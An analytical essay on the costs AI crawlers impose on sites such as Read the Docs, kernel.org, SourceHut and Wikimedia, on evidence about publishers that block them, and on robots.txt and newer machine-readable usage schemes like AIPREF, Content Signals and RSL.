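The best-known bandwidth bill comes from Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software. In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages from it, including almost ten in a single day. Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) puts the cost at over $5,000, or about seven cents a gigabyte. A bug made the crawler download the same files hundreds of times. Checking the date each file last changed before downloading it again would have avoided nearly all of the traffic. One 5.9-megabyte file, for example,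 had not changed since 2021.

This was an extreme case, and Read the Docs' figures for ordinary AI crawling are much lower. After it blocked the bots that its CDN classed as AI crawlers, downloads fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. It estimated that the traffic would cost about $50 a day if the CDN served none of it from stored copies. That matters to a project with a small budget, but it is much less than a programmer's wages.

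Read the Docs now welcomes crawlers that stay under four requests a second, or one a second for downloadable files. Such limits control bandwidth only loosely, since a crawler that downloaded one 5.9-megabyte file every second would still use about 500 gigabytes a day.

The main load that scrapers put on kernel.org is computation. The website shows each change to the Linux code, called a commit, as a page that the server builds on request. Linuxiac's *Kernel.org Battles AI Crawlers Generating Millions of Daily Requests* reports that Ryabitsev's team runs about 90 processor cores in five locations, and that 14 to 16 of them are always busy building these pages for scrapers. Developers who copy the code with the version-control program Git use about ten cores, and people who browse the site use about 2.5, according to Pinggy's *AI Crawlers Cost More CPU Than Real Traffic* (2026). Scrapers therefore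 use more processor time than all legitimate users together, as Ryabitsev himself says in a passage quoted in Willison's *Creepy crawlies* (2026).

Ryabitsev counts about six million requests for commit pages a day, and a filter stops roughly two thirds of them. If the other two million all come from scrapers and keep 15 cores busy, each page takes about 0.65 seconds of processor time. At the earlier price of five cents per core-hour, those cores cost $18 a day, or less than a thousandth of a cent per page. This is much lower than the tenth of a cent in the break-even calculation for a page with a database query. The higher figure is plausible only for pages that need much more processing, or if it includes staff time and spare capacity.

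SourceHut, a small company that hosts open-source projects, complains mainly about lost staff time. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, its founder, DeVault (2025), wrote that for several months he had spent between 20% and 100% of his time each week fending off crawlers. The crawlers used tens of thousands of addresses, often with a browser's user agent, to request pages that take a lot of computation to serve, such as the full history of every file. SourceHut had dozens of short outages a week, and important projects were delayed by weeks or months.

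DeVault's estimate comes to between 8 and 40 hours of a 40-hour week spent dealing with bots, or $320 to $1,600 at $40 an hour. By the same reckoning, the processors at kernel.org cost about $126 a week. DeVault estimated his own time in an angry polemic, but Ryabitsev backed him up and said he too was usually busy with bots.

On its status page, SourceHut (2025) logged 336.5 hours of "downtime" for an incident that began in January 2025 and another 168.5 hours in March. These figures overstate the outages because they measure how long each incident stayed open. During the January incident, the company reported that its defences were containing the problem.

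But the crawlers slowed the site badly again on Christmas Eve, according to SourceHut's *git.sr.ht disrupted by LLM crawler botnets* (2025). On 6 June 2026, they got past the usual defences, and SourceHut switched off many of the site's pages to keep the rest running (SourceHut, 2026). It narrowed the restrictions within two hours. In August, SourceHut was still reporting outages, and it complained that demand from AI had also raised the price of the hardware needed for extra capacity.

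Between January 2024 and April 2025, the bandwidth Wikimedia used for images, video and other media grew by 50%, which Mueller and colleagues attribute largely to bots collecting images for AI models. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many readers played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour, and some readers had to wait for pages to load. People caused this surge, but Mueller and colleagues believe Wikimedia would have absorbed it if bots had not already taken up part of its spare capacity.

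### Whether better software would remove the cost

Some of these sites could spend far less on serving crawlers. At Read the Docs, the buggy crawler was following an old redirect to an address that the CDN did not cache. It repeatedly fetched files that had not changed for years, which is the easiest kind of traffic to cache. Read the Docs planned to correct the redirect, and doing so earlier would probably have prevented most of the $5,000 bill.

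The objection also applies to kernel.org. The Linux code has about 1.48 million commits, and the site hosts more than 900 forks (copies of the project) that share most of those commits. Crawlers visit every commit in every fork. That makes at least 1.3 billion addresses, so a cache that treats each address as a separate page will rarely have a copy ready. But most of these addresses lead to duplicate content, and a commit never changes. At 0.65 seconds per page, 15 cores could build one page for every distinct commit in about 18 hours, and the site could then reuse those pages.

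A demonstration site on the domain of the caching program Varnish takes this approach and serves all 924 repositories from a single copy of the code. The demonstration is simpler than the real site, where the forks also contain their maintainers' own work. Crawlers request other views of each commit too, such as a plain list of the lines it changed, so the real task is several times larger. Still, much of the processor time that kernel.org uses on scrapers looks avoidable.

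Caching helps less elsewhere. Wikimedia already has one of the largest caching systems on the web, and the 65% figure describes the requests that get past it. A cache also doesn't reduce the number of bytes a site sends, which was the problem with Wikimedia's images. Library catalogues can store the results of common searches, but a crawler that tries every combination of search terms and filters rarely repeats a search.

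A better option for Wikimedia might be to offer its media files in bulk. HaeB, a team member at the *Signpost*, the Wikipedia community's newspaper, pointed out that there had been no public bulk copy of these files for over a decade. Anyone who wanted the whole collection had to download the files one at a time. Mueller replied that bots also scrape text that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, probably because their operators prefer a single tool that works on any website. Both points seem right, which suggests that a bulk copy would help with careful operators but do little about the rest.

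Another problem with the objection is that each site would have to repair its own software, whereas a crawler's operator can add a check for unchanged files once and reduce the load on every site the crawler visits. EFF, a digital rights organisation, recommends that sites prepare static copies of their pages, but concedes that its suggestions are technically advanced and incomplete. Some institutions in Weinberg's study had recently upgraded their systems and hardly noticed the bots, which supports the case for better software. Others had no money for an upgrade, or had managers who did not want to pay to rebuild something that already worked.

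### How common the problem is

Individual cases come from sites that had trouble, so they can't show how many sites do. Two surveys from April 2025 cover more sites but have a milder form of the same bias.

Weinberg's survey was for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University that advises galleries, libraries, archives and museums. It went out on professional mailing lists, and 43 institutions in Europe, North America and Oceania replied. Weinberg then interviewed nine live and eight by email. Thirty-nine of the 43 institutions had seen traffic grow. Of those, 27 attributed the growth at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not, and two could not tell. Thirty-two institutions were taking measures against bots. Weinberg warns that institutions with bot problems were more likely to answer.

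Weinberg's summary states that the 27 institutions blamed bots collecting AI training data. The questionnaire's title mentioned AI, but the question asked only about "bot traffic". Weinberg acknowledges that respondents inferred the bots' purpose from their behaviour. The survey is therefore good evidence that many institutions had trouble with bots, but weaker evidence about how much of that trouble came from AI companies. Some respondents had detected bots that did no noticeable harm.

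Shearer and Walk (2025), in *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, surveyed members of the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR), whose websites provide free access to research papers and data. They received 66 replies, including 22 from Europe and 22 from the United States and Canada. More than 90% of respondents encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week, and "many" reported disruption, according to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*. Amell (2025) makes the stronger claim that over 90% had problems that led to slow service or outages. Knowledgespeak's wording is probably closer to the survey's result, since it distinguishes repositories that saw bots from those that bots disrupted.

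Later reports suggest that the problem has continued, but contain no new figures. UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026) describes a website that COAR has since set up to advise repository managers. Goldenberg-Hart's *Dealing with AI Bots* relays the announcement of that site, in which COAR concluded that there was no "silver bullet" and that repositories would have to keep dealing with such traffic.

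Both surveys probably miss some of the early load. Weinberg said in a Scholarly Kitchen interview, *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline?* (2025), that a first wave of bots might raise a server's load from 15% to 35% without anyone noticing. Staff find out when a later wave pushes it to 90%. Before bots caused problems, few institutions had any reason to count them, and one had rejected a proposal to monitor them because its leaders did not think it was worth the money.

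### Who finally pays

PatronView's owner pays for its servers and spends hours on firewall rules. Most of the other sites pass the cost on. Wikimedia's donors pay for its data centres and for the engineers who keep bots from overwhelming them. Universities and museums pay from their own budgets, and nearly all of Weinberg's respondents reported spending more staff time on the problem. Small collections inside large organisations may not see a bill at all, because even a large surge in their traffic is trivial for the whole organisation.

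Customers of a shared host can end up paying for crawlers that visit other customers' sites. In Weinberg's survey, a company that hosts collections for many institutions had raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic. Read the Docs relies on free credits from Amazon and Cloudflare, so these companies bear part of its cost until the year's credits run out. Amazon can also gain from crawling. One respondent found that bots running on Amazon's servers were visiting a collection that Amazon also hosted, and the institution was paying Amazon for protection against them.

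Users also lose out when staff have to put off other work. Ryabitsev had less time for b4, a tool he maintains for kernel developers, although he partly attributed this to a move between data centres. At Wikimedia, crawlers hit the bug tracker and the code review system, which volunteers use to improve the software.

Readers and researchers lose access during outages. Some of Weinberg's respondents learned that their collections were offline from a stream of emails one morning. Defences against crawlers can also block people. One collection's filter wrongly classified a school as a bot, and the staff could only advise the school to contact the company that ran the filter. Hosting bills don't include these harms, so a site that counts only its bills will underestimate the harm crawlers cause.

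The crawler's operator paid in only one of these cases. The company behind the 73 terabytes, whose crawler had identified itself, reimbursed Read the Docs for the bandwidth after Read the Docs complained. The following month, someone used a Facebook tool to download another ten terabytes. Read the Docs wrote to the contact address in the user agent, but the email bounced, and Facebook never replied to its other messages. SourceHut has no one to complain to, because the crawlers that cause its outages do not reveal who runs them.

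## Deciding which crawlers to admit

Site owners can seldom recover what a crawler costs them, so they have to decide in advance which crawlers to admit. The decision depends largely on what the pages will be used for. A site probably loses few visitors by refusing a training crawler, but it may lose more by refusing an AI search crawler. A robots.txt rule against OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher appears to have no effect.

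### What refusing each kind of crawler costs

A training crawler never sends visitors. An owner who refuses it saves the serving cost and keeps new pages out of the AI company's own crawl, which leaves the owner something to license. The drawback is that future models may have less information about the site or its products. Withholding pages and losing coverage in models both take effect slowly, because the company keeps the pages it has already copied, and a finished model does not change when a site edits its robots.txt.

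An AI search crawler can send visitors to a site, so refusing one harms the site more directly than refusing a training crawler. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a study by Lin in which news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler, but not when they blocked its training crawler.

Many site owners already treat training and search crawlers differently. Cloro's *Do Sites That Block GPTBot Get Cited Less by ChatGPT?* (2026) found that 13.9% of 1,058 prominent domains refused GPTBot, while only 3.4% refused OAI-SearchBot. News publishers are stricter. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% of top news sites blocked training bots and 71% also blocked bots that retrieve pages for answers.

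Before refusing a user-triggered fetcher, a site owner needs to know whether a robots.txt rule will work. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about test pages on their own servers and logged the requests that followed. For 99.9% of its page requests, Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested it, so an owner who wants to refuse that fetcher has to block it at the server or the CDN.

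An owner who tries such a block should start with a few pages. Chen and colleagues found that services also store failed fetches, so a page can stay out of answers even after the owner lifts the block.

### What happened to publishers that blocked

The 7% traffic loss cited earlier comes from *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026). They studied 30 large newspaper and news sites, including CNN, the BBC and the *New York Times*. To find when each site first disallowed AI crawlers, they used old robots.txt files from the HTTP Archive, which regularly records how websites are built. About three quarters of the publishers blocked AI crawlers, at different times from mid-2023.

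The researchers used traffic estimates from SimilarWeb and Semrush, two companies that track visits to websites. Because these estimates might include visits by bots, they also used Comscore's records of what a panel of American households looked at on their computers. The main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, another cause of lost visitors for news sites.

Zhao and Berman used a method called difference-in-differences, because news traffic rises and falls for many reasons and simply comparing a site's traffic before and after it blocked would be misleading. Suppose newspaper A blocks AI crawlers in August and its weekly visits fall by 10%, while visits to newspaper B, which has not blocked them, fall by 3% over the same weeks. The method assumes that A would also have lost 3% without the block, and attributes the other seven percentage points to blocking.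 The staggered dates are useful because B can serve as a comparison until it blocks too.

The estimates changed a good deal between versions of the paper:

| | First version | April 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic data | Monthly | Weekly |
| Comparison group | Publishers that blocked later | Publishers that blocked later or never |
| Total visits | Down 23% | Down about 7% within six weeks |
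| Visits by Comscore's panel | Down 14% | Down about 7%, but imprecise |
| Smaller publishers | Up about 60% for a mid-sized group | Down, but imprecise |

The result shrank by two thirds when the method changed, so it is not very stable, although the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. The later estimates also lose statistical significance after about 20 weeks, so the paper gives little reason to expect a permanent loss.

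The method works only if A's and B's traffic would have moved in parallel had neither blocked. In the first version, the publishers' traffic did follow similar paths before they blocked. Zhao and Berman also checked for other robots.txt changes made at the same time and found none to the rules for Googlebot or Bingbot. But each publisher chose when to block. If several of them also tightened a paywall or redesigned their site that month, the method would attribute the effect to blocking, and with only 30 sites, a few such coincidences could produce a 7% difference.

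It is also unclear how blocking could have driven so many readers away. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that few people reached news sites from chatbots before May 2024. They think the larger cause was that AI answers stopped mentioning the publishers, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. Blocking could have that effect within six weeks if it stopped a chatbot from loading pages live, but not by keeping new articles out of training data, because the models people were using had already been trained on the publishers' older articles.

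I would therefore expect most of any real loss to come from refusing search and live retrieval, which is also what Lin's result suggests.

 The paper is good evidence that blocking did not bring readers back to large publishers, and weaker evidence that it drove them away.

### How many visitors follow a live fetch

In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) compared live fetches and visits on glasp.co, a site they co-founded. The site has a very large number of pages, each for one YouTube video, and many include an article based on the video's transcript. Over four weeks in October and November 2026, the site received one visit from ChatGPT for every 1.24 pages that ChatGPT-User fetched.

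Cloudflare's October ratio of 782 pages per visitor also counted OpenAI's training and search crawlers. A site that blocks all of OpenAI's user agents because of this combined figure may be blocking the one most closely tied to visits.

The 0.81 figure is not the chance that a fetch leads to a visit, because only about a third of the visits from AI assistants went to pages that an assistant had fetched during the study. If the same share holds for ChatGPT, there were about 0.27 visits per fetch on those pages. At the earlier illustrative price of two cents a visitor, each fetch is still worth about half a cent, or about 270 times the cost of serving a stored copy. Some of these visitors might have come even if the site had refused the fetcher, since ChatGPT can also link to pages from its search index.

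The logs have problems too. The site's operators collected the first three days of data late and could not tell whether they had lost any. The ratio was 0.31 on those days and 0.88 afterwards. The count also leaves out visitors who did not pass the site's test meant to stop bots.

Pages with an article received 2.43 times as many visits from assistants as pages without one, after adjustment for earlier fetches and the video's age. The operators had mostly written articles for pages already in demand, so the articles may explain only part of the difference.

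Watanabe and Nakayashiki also found that 57.8% of the fetched pages had received no visit from Googlebot or Bingbot in the previous four weeks or so. Any copies of these pages in the search indexes would have been old. For a site with many obscure pages, the live fetcher may be the only AI visitor that gets a recent version.

### Whether AI services still cite blocked sites

Three companies that sell marketing or search-tracking tools have studied whether blocking AI crawlers reduces a site's citations, and their results seem to conflict. In cloro's data, the typical domain that blocked GPTBot had 0.003 ChatGPT citations per appearance in Google's results, compared with 0.417 for other domains. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often* found that about 70% of ChatGPT's news citations went to sites that disallowed its retrieval bots. Almost exactly the same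 share of top news sites block such bots, as would be expected if blocking made no difference.

Both can be right, because cloro describes the typical site and BuzzStream counts all citations together. A few publishers receive most news citations. *The New Readers* (ElBermawy, 2026) puts the top five's share at 66%. Some large publishers also license their articles to AI companies. The Associated Press disallows every OpenAI crawler but has a deal with the company, and 80% of its citations in ElBermawy's data come from ChatGPT. BuzzStream also suggests that some crawlers ignore robots.txt and that some services cite a page from its title and snippet in search results without fetching it.

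The cloro figures probably overstate the effect of blocking. At most about a quarter of the domains that blocked GPTBot also blocked OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, so most should still have been eligible for citation. Domains that blocked Google's training control or ClaudeBot also had about three quarters fewer Perplexity citations than other domains, though neither rule applies to Perplexity. Sites that block AI crawlers evidently differ from other sites in ways that affect citations, and cloro concedes that its data cannot prove causation.

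How well a block works depends heavily on the AI company, and the *New York Times* is the clearest example. It blocks all 13 major AI user agents. Between October 2025 and July 2026, ElBermawy recorded no citations of the newspaper by ChatGPT or Gemini and one by Claude, but 37,642 by Grok, 8,007 by Google's AI Overviews and 4,303 by Perplexity. The *Times* has also sued AI companies, which gives them an extra reason to avoid its pages, so another publisher's block might be less effective.

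### Why few sites left Google's AI answers

Google's AI Overviews cited the *Times* because they draw on the ordinary search index. Blocking Google-Extended, the robots.txt name that controls whether Google may train its Gemini models on a site, does not affect AI Overviews. Since 31 August 2026, site owners anywhere have been able to opt out of AI Overviews through the setting Google introduced in June. Google says that using this setting does not lower a site's search ranking.

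Hardly any sites used the setting to opt out of Google's AI features. Liu found that, of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, more than 99.5% were still cited in AI Overviews a week later. By mid-November, there was still no sign that many had opted out. The setting does work. When the search consultancy Zyppy used it on its own site, the site's appearances in Google's AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour.

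Liu concludes that most sites had not been in AI Overviews against their will, but this may be too strong. Nearly two thirds of the sites that blocked Google-Extended did so through a one-click Cloudflare option, which is weak evidence of what their owners wanted. Publishers also complained that Google was slow to provide the data they needed to judge the effect of leaving, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*.

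A publisher that dislikes AI Overviews may still have good reason to stay. Two experiments that Liu cites found that these summaries cut clicks to websites by about 40% on searches where they appear. But if a publisher leaves, Google can still write the summary from a competitor's article, and the publisher then loses the citation as well as the clicks.

### Publishers that refuse crawlers by default

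Admitting crawlers by default suits a web with few of them, but Known Agents now tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and most news publishers name only a fraction of them. Some publishers have therefore switched to an allowlist, which refuses every crawler it doesn't name. When the magazine publisher People Inc. did this at the start of 2026, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

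Dow Jones followed in May. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the *Journal* admits more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three of OpenAI's, which has a licensing deal with Dow Jones's parent company. Nolly Evans, the company's chief development officer, said the change makes clear to others that they must negotiate for access. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now disallow all bots by default.

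Reuters and Time made the same change in May. Reuters admits a bot if it pays for content, sends traffic, helps the site function or supports its advertising business. Its executives told Digiday that traffic had not fallen and that savings on serving costs could almost cover the price of the bot-blocking service. But Reuters had watched the bots on its site for two years before choosing which to block, and it still admits ChatGPT's user agent, so its experience is little evidence of what would happen to a publisher that blocked every bot.

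None of these publishers expects robots.txt to stop every scraper. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc., which also blocks bots at the server, said "friction is really the goal". A scraper that has to rent home internet connections to get past a block earns less from each page, and its customers have more reason to buy a licence instead. A public list of approved bots also helps Reuters identify unauthorized scraping.

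Allowlists take work to maintain. People Inc. broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it forgot to allow the programs that check links before an email goes out. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* suggests that small publishers are unlikely to benefit much, since they can refuse AI companies but may have nothing those companies need to license.

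Refusals can also harm people outside the negotiation. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Internet Archive's access. Large publishers that did so earlier feared that AI companies would take their articles from the archive. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to refuse AI crawlers, which could leave models with worse training data.

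### A news publisher and a documentation site

A hypothetical news publisher gets ten million visits a week, each worth two cents. AI crawlers fetch five million of its pages a week, nearly all of them stored copies, which costs the publisher $100 a week. If refusing all the crawlers reduced visits by 7%, the publisher would lose $14,000 a week, so saving on servers would not be a good enough reason to refuse them.

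The publisher should still refuse unlicensed training crawlers, because they send no readers and free access weakens the publisher's position in any negotiation. The decision is less clear for AI search crawlers. At OpenAI's October ratio, each crawled page earns 0.0026 cents in visits and costs 0.002 cents to serve. That margin is small enough that the decision depends on whether AI answers gain or lose the publisher readers overall. Refusing gains little for news that every competitor also reports, because the AI service can cite someone else. The case for withholding exclusive articles is stronger, though a paywall would protect them more reliably than robots.txt.

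Its file could begin like this:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-User
Disallow: /search

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The last group also covers Google-Extended, which opts the site out of Gemini training without affecting Google Search. Before publishing the file, the owner would need to add the bots that the site's advertising, social media and email systems depend on.

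The publisher can then test how refusing AI search crawlers affects its visits. It could refuse them in one section for two months, leave a similar section open, and compare the change in visits. Google's setting can apply to a single directory, so the same test would work for AI Overviews.

A small site that documents a free software library and carries no advertising loses no revenue when it loses a visit. If an assistant explains the library correctly, more people can use it and fewer of them write to the maintainers for help. The site therefore gains from training crawlers as well as search crawlers and fetchers, and should normally admit them all.

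Its main concern is the cost of particular pages. Suppose that crawlers request 450,000 stored pages a week at 0.002 cents each and run 50,000 searches at 0.1 cents each. The pages cost $9 and the searches $50, so closing search to crawlers saves most of the money. Maintaining an allowlist for half an hour a week, at $40 an hour, would cost $20, more than twice the cost of serving all the stored pages.

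```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /old-versions/
```

The second rule keeps crawlers away from outdated instructions, which would otherwise use up bandwidth and might end up in answers. Small sites seldom go further than this. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 82% of 569 startups' sites named no AI crawler in robots.txt, and only three blocked an AI search crawler. If crawlers ignored the documentation site's rules and began to cause outages, the site would need to block them at the server, since a longer robots.txt would not stop them.

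## Stating terms that machines can read

The news publisher in the last example wants AI services to find and cite its articles, but it does not want anyone to train on them. Robots.txt cannot express this, because its rules cover only which crawler may fetch which page. The publisher admits six crawlers and refuses the rest, and it has to infer from each crawler's name how the articles will be used.

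### Rules that name crawlers instead of uses

A site owner who objects to AI training has to know the name of every training crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* covers seven: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Google-Extended, CCBot, Applebot-Extended, Meta-ExternalAgent and ByteDance's Bytespider. Of the 18 startup sites that blocked at least one of these, only two blocked all seven. Fifteen blocked Bytespider, but only 11 blocked GPTBot. Some of these owners may have objected to one company in particular, but if they objected to training in general, nearly all their robots.txt files were incomplete.

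News publishers write longer lists. The reputable news sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?* named 15.5 AI user agents on average, and the strictest site disallowed 54 of the 63 the researchers checked for. Publishers have to update these lists whenever a company launches or renames a crawler. An allowlist avoids that work but can block useful programs, as People Inc. found when its email syndication broke.

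Even a complete list of crawlers in robots.txt does not control copies, such as the pages that scrapers sell. If a site refuses GPTBot but admits CCBot, an AI developer can download its articles from Common Crawl's collection without sending the site a request. Another website may republish an article under a more permissive robots.txt. The operator of an admitted crawler can also use a page it fetched for one purpose for another, because robots.txt permits fetching without setting conditions on use.

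Four newer schemes let owners attach conditions:

| Scheme | Who runs it | Sample line | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences (AIPREF) | IETF | `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y` | Unfinished drafts |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare | `Content-Signal: ai-train=no, search=yes` | On millions of sites |
| Really Simple Licensing (RSL) | RSL Collective, a non-profit | `License: https://example.org/license.xml` | Public since September 2025 |
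| TDM Reservation Protocol | A W3C community group | `tdm-reservation: 1` | Community report, last revised in May 2024 |

Another file, llms.txt, guides AI systems to a site's content but sets no terms for using it. Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* (2026), for example, points software to an llms.txt file that indexes the company's documentation.

### How AIPREF would work

The IETF set up its AI Preferences group in January 2025, a few months after the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan reported on. Nottingham and Krishnan chair the group, which is working on two drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines the categories of use, and *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) explains how a site attaches its preferences to pages. Unlike ACAP, the project has involved an engineer from a search company,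 Gary Illyes of Google, who also helped write RFC 9309.

The September 2026 vocabulary has three categories. `train-ai` covers using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative AI model. `ai-use` covers giving a page to such a model as input, for example when an assistant loads it to answer a question, unless the user provided the page directly. `search` covers applications whose main purpose is to select pages and send users to them, but it does not cover summaries. Results must link to the source, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the page is relevant.

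A file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

"Disallow" still controls access, and "Content-Usage" applies only to pages that the crawler may fetch. This owner allows ordinary search but refuses training and AI answers. Search overrides the other two categories, so a search company could still train a ranking model on the articles if it used the model only for search.

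The more specific path takes precedence, as with "Allow" and "Disallow", so for press releases the second "Content-Usage" line replaces the first. The second line permits training but leaves the owner's preferences on AI answers and search "unknown", the value for anything a site does not mention. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat an unknown preference, so a careful owner would repeat all three labels on every line.

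The scheme deals with use, but it only partly solves the problem of copies. A server can send the same preferences in an HTTP header with each page, and a crawler could store the header and pass it on. If it doesn't, the next user of the copy won't know the owner's preferences. Illyes and Thomson expect preferences embedded in the content itself to work better, because they would be copied along with it. But they do not define a method, since images, videos and documents would each need their own, and plain text has no standard place for such information.

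Preferences also don't apply retroactively. If an owner adds `train-ai=n` today, it applies to an article only after the crawler has loaded the new robots.txt and then fetched the article again. A company that collected the article last year has a copy with no preference attached, and may not need another copy for training.

### Why AIPREF is late

The group first planned to finish in August 2025 and seemed close in June, but when the chairs called for final comments in September, several participants raised fundamental objections. The main one, as the chairs describe it in the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is a technique, so a rule against using it resembles a rule against using the Python programming language. Search engines use AI in many steps that publishers don't object to, and a blanket refusal might accidentally remove a site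 from search.

The group then reorganised its categories around purposes and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page. It missed that deadline too. The attachment draft had expired before its editors renewed it that August, and the September vocabulary draft opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. In November, the chairs were polling the group's IETF mailing list about another meeting in February 2027.

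Much of the disagreement concerns AI answers. Open Future (2026), where the vocabulary's co-editor Paul Keller works, calls the two sides' positions on an early version of this category "irreconcilable". The editors kept a broad category then, but by March 2026 the group had removed many of its contentious terms. The August 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson contained only training and search. A publisher using that draft could have permitted search and refused training, but its preference on AI summaries would have stayed unknown. The `ai-use` category returned a month later.

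In the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), supporters of the category said that live retrieval was replacing search traffic, and that small publishers also suffered when an AI service garbled their work, as with "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sites. One opponent replied that controlling what people do with information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. Participants also worried that a broad ban on AI could affect accessibility tools that read pages aloud or translate them. A 75% majority therefore wanted to drop a requirement that search excerpts be verbatim.

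The accessibility objection is a good reason to define the category narrowly, but a weaker reason to leave it out. Without the category, publishers would have no standard way to address the AI answers that many of them worry about most.

The hardest case to define is when a user pastes a web address into a chatbot, a case where OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on fetchers. `ai-use` applies when an assistant chooses the pages itself, but not when a user uploads a document. The group has not decided whether pasting an address counts as providing the page directly. If it does, a refusal of AI use would not cover the request.

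The definition of training has also shifted. In an April poll, people in the room strongly favoured a broad definition covering AI models in general. The September draft covers only generative models and exempts those that classify or rank content, such as spam filters. Some participants had warned against this approach because a company could train a model for one purpose and later use it to generate text.

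Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from a company that sells website-auditing tools, found no deployment in October 2026 beyond the editors' own demonstrations. No AI company could fully commit to the drafts while the categories in them were still changing. The closest thing to a commitment is the promise by Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to honour a shared opt-out in robots.txt, but that promise covers only training. Even a finished standard would not itself oblige companies to follow a preference, as Keller and Thomson make clear. Any legal obligation depends on the country.

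### Content Signals

Cloudflare introduced its own version in September 2025, while the IETF group was reconsidering its approach. A customer who wants search listings and nothing else can write:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

The `ai-input` signal covers roughly the same uses as AIPREF's `ai-use`. Cloudflare also puts a notice in the file's comments, which crawlers skip. It states that anyone who accesses the site agrees to abide by the signals, and that any restriction is a reservation of rights under EU copyright law. The notice is meant more for lawyers than for crawlers, and courts would have to decide its legal force.

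In 2026, Cloudflare began testing a fourth field, called "content-use" in its documentation, that states what a crawler may keep. Lumar's *Content Signals* writes it as `use` and gives three values. With `use=immediate`, the crawler should keep nothing after the immediate task. With `use=reference`, it may keep an index entry and an excerpt with a link back, and `use=full` permits more. AIPREF has no equivalent. The other signals don't limit storage, so an operator that loads a page to answer one question could keep it for years. Even with the new field, a site would struggle to check whether the operator had deleted its copy.

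Cloudflare adds Content Signals by default to the robots.txt files it manages for more than 3.8 million domains. Lumar describes crawlers' use of the signals as "nil", since no crawler operator has committed to honouring them. Google's John Mueller has confirmed that Google does not act on them, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Google's tool for site owners may report the Content Signals line as "Syntax not understood", although Cloudflare has seen no effect on crawling or search rankings.

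Something similar happened to ACAP, whose commands the major search engines also didn't read. Cloudflare is in a stronger position than the newspaper associations were because it can block a crawler at its own servers, but that ability doesn't make the signal effective until a crawler operator agrees to read it.

Outside Cloudflare's defaults, few sites use the line. It appeared on 26 of the 569 startup sites. Only one file in that sample had the markers of a Cloudflare-managed section, so most of the lines probably came from site owners or other templates. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, found it at 21 of 502 news publishers. The Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet* refuses both AI input and training. Other publishers, including *De Ware Tijd* in Suriname, refuse training but leave `ai-input` blank, so they state no preference about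 AI answers.

### Licences and rights reservations

AIPREF and Content Signals let an owner answer yes or no. Really Simple Licensing also lets the owner name a price. Eckart Walther, a co-creator of the RSS format for news feeds, and Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, launched it in September 2025. The site adds one line to robots.txt:

```
License: https://example.org/license.xml
```

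The address leads to a file with the licence terms, written so that software can read them. A publisher could, for example, permit search for free and charge for each page crawled or each AI answer that draws on the page. A separate file has room for conditions that would not fit on a single line. The RSL Collective also plans to negotiate payments for its members, much as collecting societies do for musicians.

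RSL's early backers, including Yahoo, Medium and Reddit, had content to license, and none of them was a large AI developer. A price in a public file helps a developer that already wants a licence, because it doesn't have to negotiate separately with every small site. But a developer that thinks it can use the pages for free has no more reason to open the licence file than to obey "Disallow".

The TDM Reservation Protocol is older and narrower. TDM stands for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, which EU copyright law permits unless the rightholder has reserved its rights. A site can state its reservation in an HTTP header, in a file on its server or inside the page:

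```
<meta name="tdm-reservation" content="1">
```

The value 1 reserves the rights, and a second field can point to a policy that explains how to get permission. Unlike robots.txt, the tag in the page can remain in a copy if the crawler keeps the page's code. But the tag cannot distinguish an AI search index from a training collection unless the owner explains the difference in the policy.

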